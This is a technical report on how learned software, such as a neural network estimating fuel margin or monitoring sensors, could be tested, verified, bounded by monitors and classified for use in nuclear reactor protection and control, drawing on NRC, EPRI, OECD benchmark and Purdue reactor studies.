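EDF Energy (2024), which operates nuclear power stations in Britain, sets out the formula's assumptions in a presentation on testing. Testers must draw the tests at random from an operational profile, a probability model of the conditions the equipment will meet in use. The result of one test must not influence another, and the testers must notice every failure.

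Real accidents are too rare to supply enough tests. If a plant had one real demand a year, 2,995 demands would take 2,995 reactor-years. Testers therefore have to simulate nearly all of them, with a simulator that generates accidents at random in realistic proportions. A case study in REF 2021, a national assessment of British university research, reports that statistical testing of control equipment required new models of this kind, including models of reactor accidents. The testing also required new ways of defining tests, because existing methods did not sample at random.

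Computing time is probably the smaller problem. If one simulated accident takes ten minutes, 29,956 of them take about 208 days on one processor, or about two days on a hundred. Getting the proportions right is harder, because there is little data on how often rare accidents happen or how they vary.

Random testing can miss a serious weakness even when the profile is perfect. Suppose a seized pump accounts for one demand in 10,000, and the network fails every time it happens but never otherwise. Its overall failure probability is then 0.0001, well within a target of 0.001. There is a 74 percent chance that 2,995 random tests include no seized pump, in which case the network would pass. The claim about its average reliability would be true, but the network would give no protection in an accident that the plant must withstand. If the profile were also wrong, and seized pumps made up one demand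 in 100, the real failure probability would be ten times the target.

Testers can deal with this by testing each kind of accident separately. With 20 kinds, a claim of one failure in 1,000 for each would take 59,900 tests. That is feasible, but it covers only the listed kinds, and testers still have to sample fairly within each one. For example, a pump can seize at high or low power, with fresh or used fuel, and quickly or slowly.

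The number of independent tests is also easy to overstate. A ten-second accident might contain 200 sets of readings, which could yield 200 correct estimates. Those readings are closely related, so the whole accident counts as one test, which the network passes if it calls for a trip in time.

Noticing every failure requires a correct answer to compare with. For DNBR, that answer comes from a simulation, and it can depend heavily on one uncertain number. In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) ran five simulations of the same bundle of fuel rods, changing only the coefficient for how much coolant mixes between neighbouring channels. The DNBR at the critical location varied by more than 45 percent. An influential 1982 report recommended a coefficient of 0.02 for all bundles, but calibration for this bundle had given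 0.0044. A network trained and tested on simulations with the wrong coefficient could pass every test and still give wrong DNBR values in the plant.

Developers might not have the complete protection system available for months of testing. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand (2020)* derives a bound for a whole software-based system from failure-free tests of its components. This method could suit the fuel-margin network, which developers can run on ordinary computers long before the plant's cabinets exist. Developers would still need evidence that the components work together.

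### Attaching an uncertainty to each estimate

Statistical testing yields one figure for a whole population of demands, whereas uncertainty methods give a range for each estimate. A protection system could trip when the low end of that range reached the limit, so it would trip earlier when the network's estimate was more uncertain.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025), a review with an NRC co-author, traces the uncertainty to noisy data, gaps in the data, use outside the range of the data, an unsuitable model, and randomness in training. These causes usually overlap, so the methods below mostly measure their combined effect.

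| Method | How it produces a range |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | The computer repeats the estimate with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the results vary |
| Deep ensemble | Developers train several networks from different random starts, and each predicts both a value and a spread |
| Bayesian neural network | Each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value, so the estimate has one too |
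| Gaussian process | The model predicts from its similarity to training examples and becomes less certain farther from them |
| Conformal prediction | Developers measure a finished model's errors on held-back examples and use them to set the range |

Dropout and Bayesian networks normally use random draws while they run. Designers of a reactor trip function would have to fix those draws in advance, or the same readings could produce different votes.

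Wu and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 artificial data points with a known standard deviation, which rose from 0.1 at the edges to 1.0 in the middle. Dropout, the Gaussian process and basic conformal prediction missed this pattern because they gave ranges of nearly constant width. A deep ensemble and an adaptive form of conformal prediction came closest to the true spread.

They then used data from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor, to predict how the neutron level varies along a fuel assembly. Dropout, the ensemble and the Bayesian network all predicted the measurements well but gave different uncertainty ranges, with the ensemble's the narrowest and dropout's the widest. Although the ensemble had done well on the artificial data, the researchers warned that it might understate the uncertainty where the data varied a lot. Nobody knows the true spread in a real problem,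 so it is hard to tell which ranges are right. The researchers also wanted the ranges to widen outside the training data, as a reactor trip function would need, but their examples barely tested this.

Conformal prediction puts a range around each of a model's estimates, with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the model is poor. Developers hold back *n* examples, calculate the size of the model's error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a 95 percent range, they take the error at position 0.95(*n* + 1), rounded up, and add it to and subtract it from each new estimate. With 300 examples, that is the 286th error. If the new case comes from the same population as the held-back examples, the range contains the true value at least 95 percent of the time, on average.

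*Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* applied this method to critical heat flux with 300 held-back examples. The range covered 93.1 percent of the test data, slightly short of the target. The researchers attributed the shortfall to the range's constant width, but chance could also explain it, because with 300 examples the coverage varies between held-back sets with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points.

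An adaptive version covered 96.9 percent, with ranges that extended on average 22.8 percent either side of the estimate. The ranges were widest, sometimes more than 100 percent, in the transition between DNB and dryout, in which a film of liquid on the heated surface disappears. In another method, the network learned its upper and lower bounds during training. One version of this method gave an upper bound below its own estimate in 598 cases, or 2.6 percent of the data, and the researchers flagged those predictions as unreliable.

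Ranges this wide would reduce a plant's operating margin. If the DNBR had an uncertainty of 22.8 percent and the limit were 1.30, a system using the low end of the range would trip at an estimate of about 1.68. The illustrative setpoint calculated earlier, with a total error of 7 percent, was 1.39.

The guarantee also averages over all conditions, so a method could cover 95 percent of cases overall but none of those involving a seized pump. The guarantee no longer applies if conditions in the plant come from a different population than the held-back examples, which is when operators would most need a warning. Higher coverage also requires more data. A 99.9 percent range needs at least 999 held-back examples to be finite.

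### The critical heat flux benchmark

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, has organised the largest public comparison of learned models in this area. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of its first phase. Participants trained their models on 24,579 measurements from heated vertical tubes, collected over 60 years and drawn from 59 sources. The organisers then tested the models on 560 measurements that the participants had not seen.

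Thirty-one institutions submitted 48 models. Thirty of the models were neural networks (including one from the NRC), 17 used decision trees, and one was a Gaussian process. The organisers compared them with a standard lookup table, which engineers use to find the critical heat flux for given conditions.

On unseen points within the range of the training data, the best models had errors two to three times smaller than the table's. About 250 of the unseen points were outside that range, most because the tube was wider than 16 millimetres. For these wide tubes, the best models still had up to half the table's error, but accuracy was much lower than on the original data. Neural networks lost more accuracy there than tree-based models.

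The organisers also asked for predictions along ten lines, each varying one quantity with the others fixed. Most models showed no obvious sign of overfitting. But their predictions differed widely where there were no measurements, even inside the overall range of the data. This is a good reason to check combinations of readings as well as each reading by itself.

Nearly all the models used the heated length of the tube as an input. Le Corre and colleagues point out that this length correlates with critical heat flux in the database but does not cause it. A model that relies on the correlation can be accurate for similar tubes but inaccurate for a reactor, where the relationship may differ.

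The first phase was also limited as evidence about reactors. It covered only uniform heating, whereas power varies along a real fuel rod (Iskhakov, 2025, *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data*). The next phase will cover uncertainty, transfer to new shapes, and ways of interpreting the models, according to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Participants will work first on ring-shaped channels and unevenly heated tubes, with submissions due in September 2027, and later on rod bundles.

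Furlong and colleagues have already applied models trained on tube data to rod bundles. They froze the trained models and installed them in CTF, a program that simulates coolant flow between fuel rods. They then simulated 4,935 experiments on square bundles of nine to 25 rods. The simulation failed to converge in 72 cases, mostly at low flow, which left 4,863 for the comparison.

| Method | Median error in tubes | Median error in bundles |
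|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% |
| Table corrected by a network, without heated length | 6.9% | 15.5% |
| Network alone, with heated length | 5.4% | 18.3% |
| Table corrected by a network, with heated length | 5.1% | 21.8% |

The tube figures for the learned models are averages over 20 training runs. Most learned models still beat the lookup table in bundles, although they had not been trained on bundle data. However, the model that did best in tubes did worst of these three learned models in bundles, so its tube test score was a poor guide to its accuracy there. The most accurate model listed still had an error above 25 percent in 29 percent of cases. All the methods tended to underestimate critical heat flux, which is the safer direction, and some of the error comes from CTF's calculation of the coolant conditions.

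The researchers also measured how unfamiliar the bundles were. In 67.0 percent of cases, every input was within its range in the tube data, but only 48.7 percent of cases had a combination of inputs inside the region enclosed by the training data. Adding heated length as an input reduced that share to 35.6 percent. Checking each reading against its own range would therefore have accepted many combinations outside that region.

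These results concern critical heat flux, which is only one of the two quantities in the DNBR ratio. The fuel-margin network would also have to infer the actual heat flux at the worst place in the core from a few readings.

### Proving facts about a network

A proof can cover every condition in a region, while tests cover only the conditions tried. Useful proofs may be practical for a network as small as the fuel-margin network, which has 128 units in its two layers.

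Suppose each unit is either off, outputting zero when its sum is negative, or on, passing a positive sum through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of off and on units, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a computer can find the largest and smallest values of that formula over a bounded region. But 128 units could have up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so verification programs try to rule out most of them without examining each one.

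A network with two units shows how. Let its inputs *a* and *b* each be between 0 and 1, and let

*y* = max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*)

The program must prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output at most 1, so a quick bound on *y* is 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The program then splits the problem into two cases. If *a* is at least *b*, the second unit is off and *y* is *a* − *b*, which is at most 1. If *b* is larger, the first unit is off and *y* is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the claim for infinitely many inputs. Larger networks need more splits, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of units.

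The developers of the fuel-margin network could try to prove, for all readings within stated ranges, that

- a change of half a percent in any reading changes the estimate by no more than 0.02
- less flow never raises the estimate if the other readings stay the same
- the estimate is below the trip setpoint whenever power is above 90 percent and flow is below 60 percent

A program can check each of these properties because each is a precise statement about the network's inputs and outputs. "The network estimates the margin correctly" cannot be checked this way until someone defines the correct margin for every set of readings. Any mistake in the property also carries over to the proof. For example, if the stated ranges leave out reversed flow, the proof does not cover a seized pump.

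A developer might use the simulation as the definition, but it is far too large for a program to analyse in the same way. A simple formula that always gives a safe upper limit for the margin would be easier to use, and a proof could show that the network's output never exceeds that limit. Such a formula would probably be cautious, though. If it were accurate enough to protect the fuel without wasting much margin, the owner could use it for the trip instead of the network.

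Tests and proofs can work together. Let *e* be the largest difference between the network and the simulation at the tested points, and let *d* be the greatest distance from any condition to its nearest tested point. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the steepest rates at which the network and the simulation can change, then everywhere in the region

difference ≤ *e* + (*L*₁ + *L*₂)*d*

Suppose developers scale six inputs to run from 0 to 1 and test every combination of ten evenly spaced values of each, a million in all. If they measure distance by the largest change in any one input, *d* is 0.05. With both rates equal to 2, the second term adds 0.2 to the possible error in DNBR. Halving that contribution would take 64 million tests. A program can prove a value for *L*₁, but *L*₂ depends on the physics, so engineers would have to justify it separately.

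A formula may not state the property its writer intended. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, verified the controls of a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear storage facility. They used model checking, in which a program examines every state that a model of the design can reach. They describe one of their formulas as guaranteeing that critical radiation always triggers the robot's emergency mode. Read literally, the formula states that the robot will certainly, at some point, meet critical radiation while in emergency mode, which would not rule out a slow or missed response. A separate requirement does link each radiation reading to the correct speed command. A reviewer of the fuel-margin network would have to check the formulas as closely as the proofs.

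### Finding the neurons that matter

Another approach is to look inside a network for the parts responsible for its answers. Lee (2025) tried this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, using Gemma, a small general-purpose language model. Lee trained it further on questions and answers about boiling water reactors, then identified the six neurons in one late layer whose activity had changed most.

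The training raised the model's average score from 0.027 to 0.150 on a measure of how closely its wording matched reference answers. Silencing all six neurons together lowered the score to 0.139, a statistically significant drop but only about 9 percent of the improvement. Most of the six made no significant difference when silenced alone. Lee silenced only the neurons that had changed most, so the study does not show how much silencing six others would lower the score.

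Lee overstates the method by presenting it as a pathway to "nuclear-grade" assurance. The score measures wording, and Lee acknowledges that it does not verify factual accuracy. More importantly, an engineer can know which parts of a network influence an answer without knowing whether the answer is right. If six units in the fuel-margin network dominated its response to slowing pumps, testers would have a good idea of where to look for errors, but they would still have to compare the network's estimates with the correct margins.

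### A simple monitor beside the network

Designers can also accept that they will never fully verify the network and instead limit the effects of its mistakes. Abeywickrama and colleagues put a "safety wrapper" between their robot's navigation software and its motors. If the radiation dose passes one threshold, the wrapper slows the robot and ignores commands from the navigation software or a human operator. Above a higher threshold, it stops the robot until someone retrieves it.

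The wrapper is simple enough to check thoroughly. The basic model had 209 states and 415 transitions, and the model checker confirmed that it always behaves the same way in the same circumstances and never gets stuck. The navigator was also conventional software, and the researchers left learned components to future work. Still, if the wrapper can overrule every command, its speed limits should hold however the navigator chooses its commands.

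For the fuel-margin network, the monitor could be the pump-speed trip. Technicians can test its comparison at every possible pump-speed reading, whereas the network can receive far too many combinations of readings to test them all. The monitor should be able to add a trip but never cancel one, because a monitor that could block the network's vote to prevent false alarms could also disable the protection.

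Which part then performs the safety function depends on what the monitor covers.

| Monitor | Part that performs the safety function |
|---|---|
| Conventional trips that protect the fuel in every design basis event | The monitor |
| A pump-speed trip that covers only loss of flow | The monitor for loss of flow, the network for the other events |
| A check that votes to trip when the readings are unlike the training data | The network for familiar readings, the check for unfamiliar ones |

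Safety analysts can check whether the plant relies on the network by removing the network from the calculation. If the plant stays within its limits in every event, the monitor performs the function, and the owner mainly has to show that the network cannot interfere with the monitor. If the plant exceeds a limit in any event, it relies on the network in that event, and the owner needs evidence about the network even with a proof about the monitor.

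A check for unfamiliar readings is the least complete of these arrangements. Let *u* be the share of demands with unfamiliar readings, *m* the chance that the check misses them, and *a* and *b* the network's failure probabilities for familiar and unfamiliar readings. The trip then fails with probability

(1 − *u*)*a* + *u* × *m* × *b*

Suppose one demand in 100 is unfamiliar, and the network fails on half of the unfamiliar demands but on only one in 10,000 of the familiar ones. Without a check, the trip fails about 51 times in 10,000 demands. A check that catches 90 percent of unfamiliar readings reduces this to about six. A perfect check would still leave about one failure, because the network can be wrong about readings that look familiar.

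Comparing each reading with its own range would miss many unfamiliar combinations of readings, as the results of Furlong and colleagues suggest. Checking the whole combination would catch more of them but would sometimes trip the reactor when the network's estimate was good. A conventional trip avoids this problem because it responds to signs of danger in the plant and does not depend on whether the network's inputs are unfamiliar.

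## Learned functions outside the safety system

An owner can avoid most of the difficulties of a learned trip function by using the network outside the safety system. As of early December 2026, no American power reactor is publicly known to use a learned component for a safety-related function.

The known uses of learned functions are mostly in paperwork, maintenance and monitoring. The agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* includes a talk by the utility Exelon on automating its corrective action programme, through which plant staff report problems. Other software monitors pumps for wear or sensors for drift. Researchers have also used a learned controller to adjust the power of a small university reactor.

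### Checking safety sensors while the plant runs

Technicians have traditionally recalibrated a plant's redundant safety sensors at every refuelling. The NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6895, 2006) cites studies in which less than 5 percent of the instruments needed correction. Unnecessary calibration can also damage equipment, so utilities wanted software that could identify the sensors needing attention.

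On-line monitoring software estimates what each sensor should read and tracks the difference between the estimate and the actual reading. The simplest versions compare redundant sensors with one another. Learned versions also use relationships between different quantities, such as power, temperature and flow. One type is a neural network that reproduces its inputs through a narrow middle layer. The layer has too few units to copy every reading separately, so the network must rely on the relationships between readings, and a drifting sensor's reading tends to differ from its estimate.

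The multivariate state estimation technique (MSET) works from stored examples of normal operation. If each column of a matrix D is a stored set of readings and x is the current set, the estimate is

x̂ = D*w*, with *w* = (Dᵀ ⊗ D)⁻¹(Dᵀ ⊗ x)

where ⊗ measures how similar two sets of readings are. In effect, the estimate is a blend of the stored examples that most resemble present conditions. MSET is a learned component because those examples determine its output, although it is not a neural network.

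The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, asked the NRC to approve on-line monitoring in general. NRC staff did so in July 2000, subject to 14 requirements. EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) reprints their evaluation and explains how a plant could comply. What the plant does about a sensor depends on how far its reading is from the estimate:

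| Deviation | Action |
|---|---|
| Within the acceptable band | None |
| Outside the band but within a second limit | Technicians calibrate the sensor at the next refuelling |
| Beyond the second limit | Operators declare the channel inoperable at once |

Engineers set the acceptable band so that there is a 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence, that a sensor within it has drifted no further than the trip setpoint allows for.

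NRC staff found this check weaker than a technician's in several ways. It tests a sensor only at the plant's current operating point, which is not where the trip would occur. It compares the sensor with an estimate, while a technician uses a test signal traceable to national standards. Nobody inspects the instrument either. EPRI argued that monitoring makes up for this by catching drift during operation. The staff agreed that, taken as a whole, monitoring gives more assurance over a fuel cycle, provided engineers put limits on the extra uncertainty and allow for it.

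EPRI's evidence included about 6,700 calibrations from 18 plants. Sensors drifted up about as often as down, and redundant sensors showed no tendency to drift together. But monitoring does not suit every sensor. Auxiliary feedwater flow is zero in normal operation, so a sensor that had failed at zero would appear to be working. The NRC excludes sensors that normally read near the bottom or top of their range, unless an owner can justify including them. Operators would need some of these sensors in an accident.

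Technicians must still calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group every fuel cycle, and every sensor at least once in eight years. In a group of four sensors with an 18-month cycle, each sensor's turn comes every six years. For a typical Westinghouse plant with four coolant loops, EPRI lists 67 suitable channels, of which technicians would have to calibrate at least 23 per cycle.

The rotation also guards against software errors. If bad training data cause the software to miss the same drift in all four sensors, the next manual calibration would reveal it in one of them, and engineers would have reason to check the rest. If the software misses drift in only one sensor, the error could last six years, but the other three divisions could still trip the reactor.

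EPRI's version of the software has no direct connection to the protection circuits. The plant computer collects the signals downstream of isolators and stores them, and the software reads the stored file. The NRC accepted that the monitoring equipment was not safety-related, but its staff required Appendix B quality assurance for the design and calculations, and verification and validation of the software, because owners would use the results to relax the calibration of safety equipment. Users must also test the software with simulated signals of known accuracy before each scheduled check.

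NRC staff wanted the limit beyond which a channel is inoperable to be recorded in the plant's technical specifications, which are part of the licence. EPRI preferred to put it in a test procedure. The staff's position seems better for a learned monitor, because an owner can usually change a procedure more easily than a licence, and a small change to this limit could leave a drifting sensor in service.

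The 2000 evaluation did not review or endorse any particular algorithm, so an owner still has to justify the chosen method to the NRC. NUREG/CR-6895 describes the main algorithms and their assumptions, including that the training data contain no errors and cover the plant's future operating range. The fuel-margin network depends on the same assumptions.

Interest in extending calibration intervals has continued. British Energy aimed to monitor nearly 2,500 transmitters, according to a report in the NRC's files. *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* considers a 2020 proposal by Analysis and Measurement Services, an engineering company, for pressure transmitters.

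### Condition monitoring and the tabletop study

Similar software can monitor pumps, valves and other machinery. NRC slides from May 2026 describe systems that collect data such as vibration, temperature and ultrasound, and find faults using methods that range from simple thresholds to machine learning. Plants have traditionally relied on periodic tests for this. According to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), the agency was collecting information from designers and vendors to support future research and guidance.

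The NRC has also examined such a system with Argonne and Sandia National Laboratories in a tabletop study, in which participants work through an application on paper. According to an NRC workshop agenda, the study is a preliminary safety analysis and evaluation of condition monitoring based on machine learning. In September 2025, Dennis said that a research information letter on the study would offer ways to evaluate a variety of AI uses. He also pointed to the 2000 evaluation and NUREG/CR-6895 as models for reviewing modern AI.

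Those precedents suggest that a safety analysis should look closely at what the owner stops doing once the monitor is in place. Take a standby pump that develops hidden faults at a small constant rate λ per month. If staff test it every *T* months, a fault goes unnoticed for half that time on average. If a monitor immediately detects a fraction *c* of the faults, the pump is unavailable for about this share of the time:

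(1 − *c*)λ*T* ÷ 2

As long as staff keep testing every three months, any faults the monitor detects improve the pump's availability. If the owner extends the interval to 12 months, the monitor has to detect 75 percent of faults to keep the pump as available as before. If it detects only 30 percent, the pump is unavailable 2.8 times as often. Faults in a standby pump may be hard for the monitor to detect, since a pump that is not running produces no vibration to analyse.

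Developers also have few real faults from which to estimate *c*. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads research on learned diagnosis and control at Purdue University, notes that a shortage of abnormal data can limit what these systems achieve.

### A classifier for cyber events at PUR-1

PUR-1 is Purdue's research reactor. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first US reactor licensed to operate with fully digital instrumentation and control. It produces little power, and natural circulation is enough to cool it. The rule that makes IEEE 603 binding covers power reactors, so nothing done at PUR-1 shows that a learned component meets the standard.

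The reactor's protection was already separate from its control system. According to a Purdue letter in the NRC's files, the protection channels come from Mirion Technologies, while the control system uses a programmable controller of a different make.

Dahm, Vasili and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization*, tested whether learned software could recognise cyberattacks on PUR-1. They used 67 signals from the reactor and 11 from its computer network. The system had three classifiers, each a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer:

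- a state classifier, which decided whether the reactor signals were abnormal
- a traffic classifier, which looked for a flood of network messages
- a false-data classifier, which decided whether someone had falsified the reactor signals

The researchers simulated a failed trip button by editing recordings of normal operation so that the button appeared pressed every 20 seconds for 26 minutes while the reactor kept running. To imitate an attacker hiding the failure, they pasted data from real trips into up to three signals. The message floods were real and raised traffic from about 30 packets per second to 870 or 24,000.

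On the main test data, the state classifier missed six of 1,252 abnormal cases and raised no false alarms. The other two classifiers made no mistakes. The researchers then falsified two channels that they had not falsified in the training data.

| Classifier | Result on the new attack |
|---|---|
| State | Missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal cases |
| Traffic | No mistakes |
| False data | Labelled all 7,522 cases as false data, when only 1,541 were |

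The false-data classifier scored perfectly on familiar attacks but could not tell the new attack from normal data at all. The main test may also have been too easy. Each input covered 20 seconds and a new input began every second, so neighbouring inputs were nearly identical. If the researchers divided the inputs at random between training and testing, the classifiers had been trained on close copies of many test cases.

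The classifiers ran on a workstation outside the control network and received data from the network through a one-way link. They could not trip the reactor or prevent a trip, but they could mislead an operator, for example by labelling true readings as false during a real fault.

### Remote power control at PUR-1

Idaho National Laboratory's press release *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) describes a demonstration that linked computers in Idaho, the PUR-1 reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic digital control loop. It then added a model trained by reinforcement learning to hold the power steady by correcting small fluctuations. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn a better score. Nobody on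 site moved a control rod by hand.

In September, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported that Purdue engineers had made the first remote, automatic, real-time adjustment of a reactor's power in the United States. This appears to be the same work.

The commands went to an auxiliary rod, not to the reactor's three control rods. Theos and colleagues describe this rod as part of a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rod contains indium, which absorbs neutrons, so moving it changes the power slightly. The rig has its own controller and can exchange data with outside computers, whereas the reactor's control system can only send data out, through a one-way link.

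Much of the software was conventional. Besides reinforcement learning, Theos and colleagues list a standard feedback controller and a predictive controller. The predictive controller uses a model of the reactor to choose rod movements within limits on power and its rate of change. If messages from the reactor go missing, a Kalman filter calculates how the reactor should be behaving. The researchers wanted the whole loop, from measurement to command, to take less than a second.

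In a related project, Chatzidakis combines learned diagnosis and forecasting with written rules that limit which control actions the software may consider. The software forecasts the result of each permitted action, scores the action, and rejects any that it predicts would break a safety constraint. The written rules are the stronger protection because they apply even when the forecast is wrong.

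Idaho National Laboratory emphasises that the reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout the experiment. That is the main reason the experiment was acceptable, but it also limits the evidence it provides about power plants. The test showed that a learned controller can make small corrections with a weak rod on a small reactor. A controller at a power plant would need to move the main control rods or change the coolant conditions, and its mistakes could be much larger.

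### Control errors and shared sensors

A controller's mistake can start the kind of event that the protection system has to stop. Software outside the safety system has already contributed to shutdowns, including two listed by Dahm and colleagues that did not involve learned components. A 2008 shutdown at the Hatch plant followed a maintenance update. At Browns Ferry in 2006, operators shut the reactor down by hand after faulty equipment overloaded a network.

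Safety analysts can often assume that a learned controller will take the worst action its equipment allows, such as withdrawing the control rods at full speed, and check that the protection system can handle it. They then don't need to predict what the controller will actually do. This works only if the equipment or simple verified software limits the controller's actions.

The controller could also make such events more frequent:

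unprotected events per year = demands on the trip per year × probability that the trip fails

Suppose the trip fails once in 100,000 demands. If a power surge requires a trip once in 100 years, a surge will go unstopped once in 10 million years on average. If a poor controller causes a surge every year, one will go unstopped once in 100,000 years on average, even though the trip itself is unchanged.

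Shared sensors create a more direct link, because a single fault can both create the need for a trip and remove one of the votes for it. Suppose the fuel-margin network controls power and takes its flow reading from the sensor in division 1 of the protection system. If that sensor sticks at a high value, the network overestimates the margin and raises the power, while the same false reading stops division 1 from voting for a trip.

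The other three divisions can still trip the reactor if one of them fails, but not if another is also out of service for maintenance.

Clause 6.3 of IEEE 603 applies when one credible event could make a non-safety system create a need for protection and also disable the channels meant to provide it. Designers must then add other channels that the event cannot disable, or other equipment that detects the event and limits its consequences. Either addition is part of the safety system. The arrangement must also work during maintenance, which designers can ensure by reducing the number of votes needed while a division is out of service, or by stopping the control system from using the shared sensors.

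A one-way data link does not solve this problem, because the false reading travels in the direction the link allows, from the protection sensor to the controller. Conventional controllers often use the middle value of several sensors, so that one stuck sensor has little effect. A network that receives all the readings separately might give the false one a lot of weight, and its developers would struggle to rule that out. It would be simpler to select the middle value first and give the network only that.

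### When people rely on the advice

Software with no connection to the protection system can still affect it through the people who act on its output. In on-line monitoring, technicians do not recalibrate a sensor because the software found no drift. Operators could likewise delay an action because the fuel-margin network showed a comfortable margin.

Operators can come to rely more on the network without any change to its software. Suppose it gives bad advice once in 1,000 times. If operators check the advice against other instruments and catch nine mistakes in ten, they act on bad advice once in 10,000 times. If years of good advice make them careless and they catch only two in ten, they act on bad advice eight times as often, even though the network's record might still look excellent.

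The three-part test barely accounts for growing reliance on a learned function. A better way to judge that reliance is to suppose the output is plausible but wrong, and ask what would reveal the mistake before it mattered. For sensor checking, the answer depends on how much calibration the owner has stopped doing.

| How the owner uses the sensor check | What would reveal a mistake | Reasonable treatment |
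|---|---|---|
| Alongside normal calibration | Calibration at every refuelling | Ordinary quality control |
| To calibrate fewer sensors each cycle | The sensors still calibrated in rotation | Not safety-related, but with the extra requirements of the 2000 evaluation |
| To decide whether to calibrate at all | Possibly nothing | Safety-related |
| To remove sensors from the trip calculation automatically | Possibly nothing until a trip is needed | Part of the safety system |

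A learned function's safety class should change when the owner gives up the last independent check on it, because the plant's protection then depends on the software being right. Before that point, extra quality requirements are probably enough, as the NRC decided in 2000. Moving every useful monitor into the safety class would discourage owners from installing equipment that finds faults earlier.

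Operators' habits are harder to regulate than calibration schedules because no document records when operators stopped checking the network's advice. An owner could occasionally give operators wrong advice in a training simulator and measure how often they notice. The network's safety class should change once operators have no other basis for a required manual action.

Purdue University quotes Chatzidakis on the possible savings from having staff monitor several reactors at once from a distant control room. If an owner cuts staff because software monitors the plant, there may be too few people to take over when the software fails. The owner should then treat the monitoring as something the plant relies on, however it was described in the original application.

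### Consequence, autonomy and the role of the software

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The NRC describes it as a set of guiding principles. According to the paper, the assurance an AI system needs depends on the consequences if it fails and on how much it can do without a person.

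Dividing the consequence and autonomy scales into low and high gives four regions. Software that sorts maintenance reports for a human reader has low consequences and low autonomy, so ordinary software practice may be enough. An automatic system for routine chores has low consequences but high autonomy, and its owner mainly needs to notice when it goes wrong. Where the consequences are high but a person makes the decision, that person needs independent information and enough time to use it. A system with high consequences and high autonomy, such as a learned reactor trip, needs the strongest evidence.

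This approach has the advantage of not requiring a failure probability. Hansen, a reporter for the news site MeriTalk, quotes the regulators' view that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". That claim is too sweeping for a frozen network that has passed enough representative tests, but it is fair for conditions that nobody thought to test. According to Hansen, the paper also recommends continuous monitoring, modular designs that make faults easier to isolate, and alerts for unusual behaviour. The regulators do not expect every country to adopt the recommendations in the same form.

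ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety from two international standards bodies, classifies AI differently. It is not specific to nuclear power and imposes no requirements. Its usage levels depend on where the AI is in relation to a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically |
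| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but only for tasks such as diagnostics |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety-related system |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Not part of the safety function, and kept from affecting it by segregation and limits on its behaviour |

The report separately sorts the technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review Class I technology. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and find additional methods to demonstrate them. Engineers cannot yet do this for Class III. A frozen fuel-margin network is probably Class II, because its developers can state the accuracy it needs and test for it. A network that kept learning inside a protection system would be closer to Class III.

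The two approaches give these results for the fuel-margin network:

| Use of the network | Consequence of an error | Autonomy | Usage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips the reactor | High | High | A1 |
| Controls power | Low if the protection system covers its worst errors, otherwise high | High | C |
| Advises operators | High if they have no other indication, otherwise low | Low | C, or A2 if the display is part of the safety system |
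| Checks sensors alongside normal calibration | Low | Low | D |
| Checks sensors so that the owner can postpone calibration | Possibly high | Low | C |

Level C is useful because it covers effects that the three-part test largely misses, such as a control error that starts an event or a missed drift that delays a trip. An owner who wanted level D for the power controller would have to show that the controller's errors could not affect protection, which would be difficult if it shared sensors with the protection system.

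The regulators' autonomy scale can make an application look safer than it is. A person decides whether to postpone a calibration, so the sensor-checking network has low autonomy on this scale. But if that person has no other evidence about the sensor, their approval of the network's result adds almost no protection. Autonomy should therefore be rated by whether the person could realistically reach a different answer. By that standard, a sensor check with no independent calibration to support it is close to automatic.
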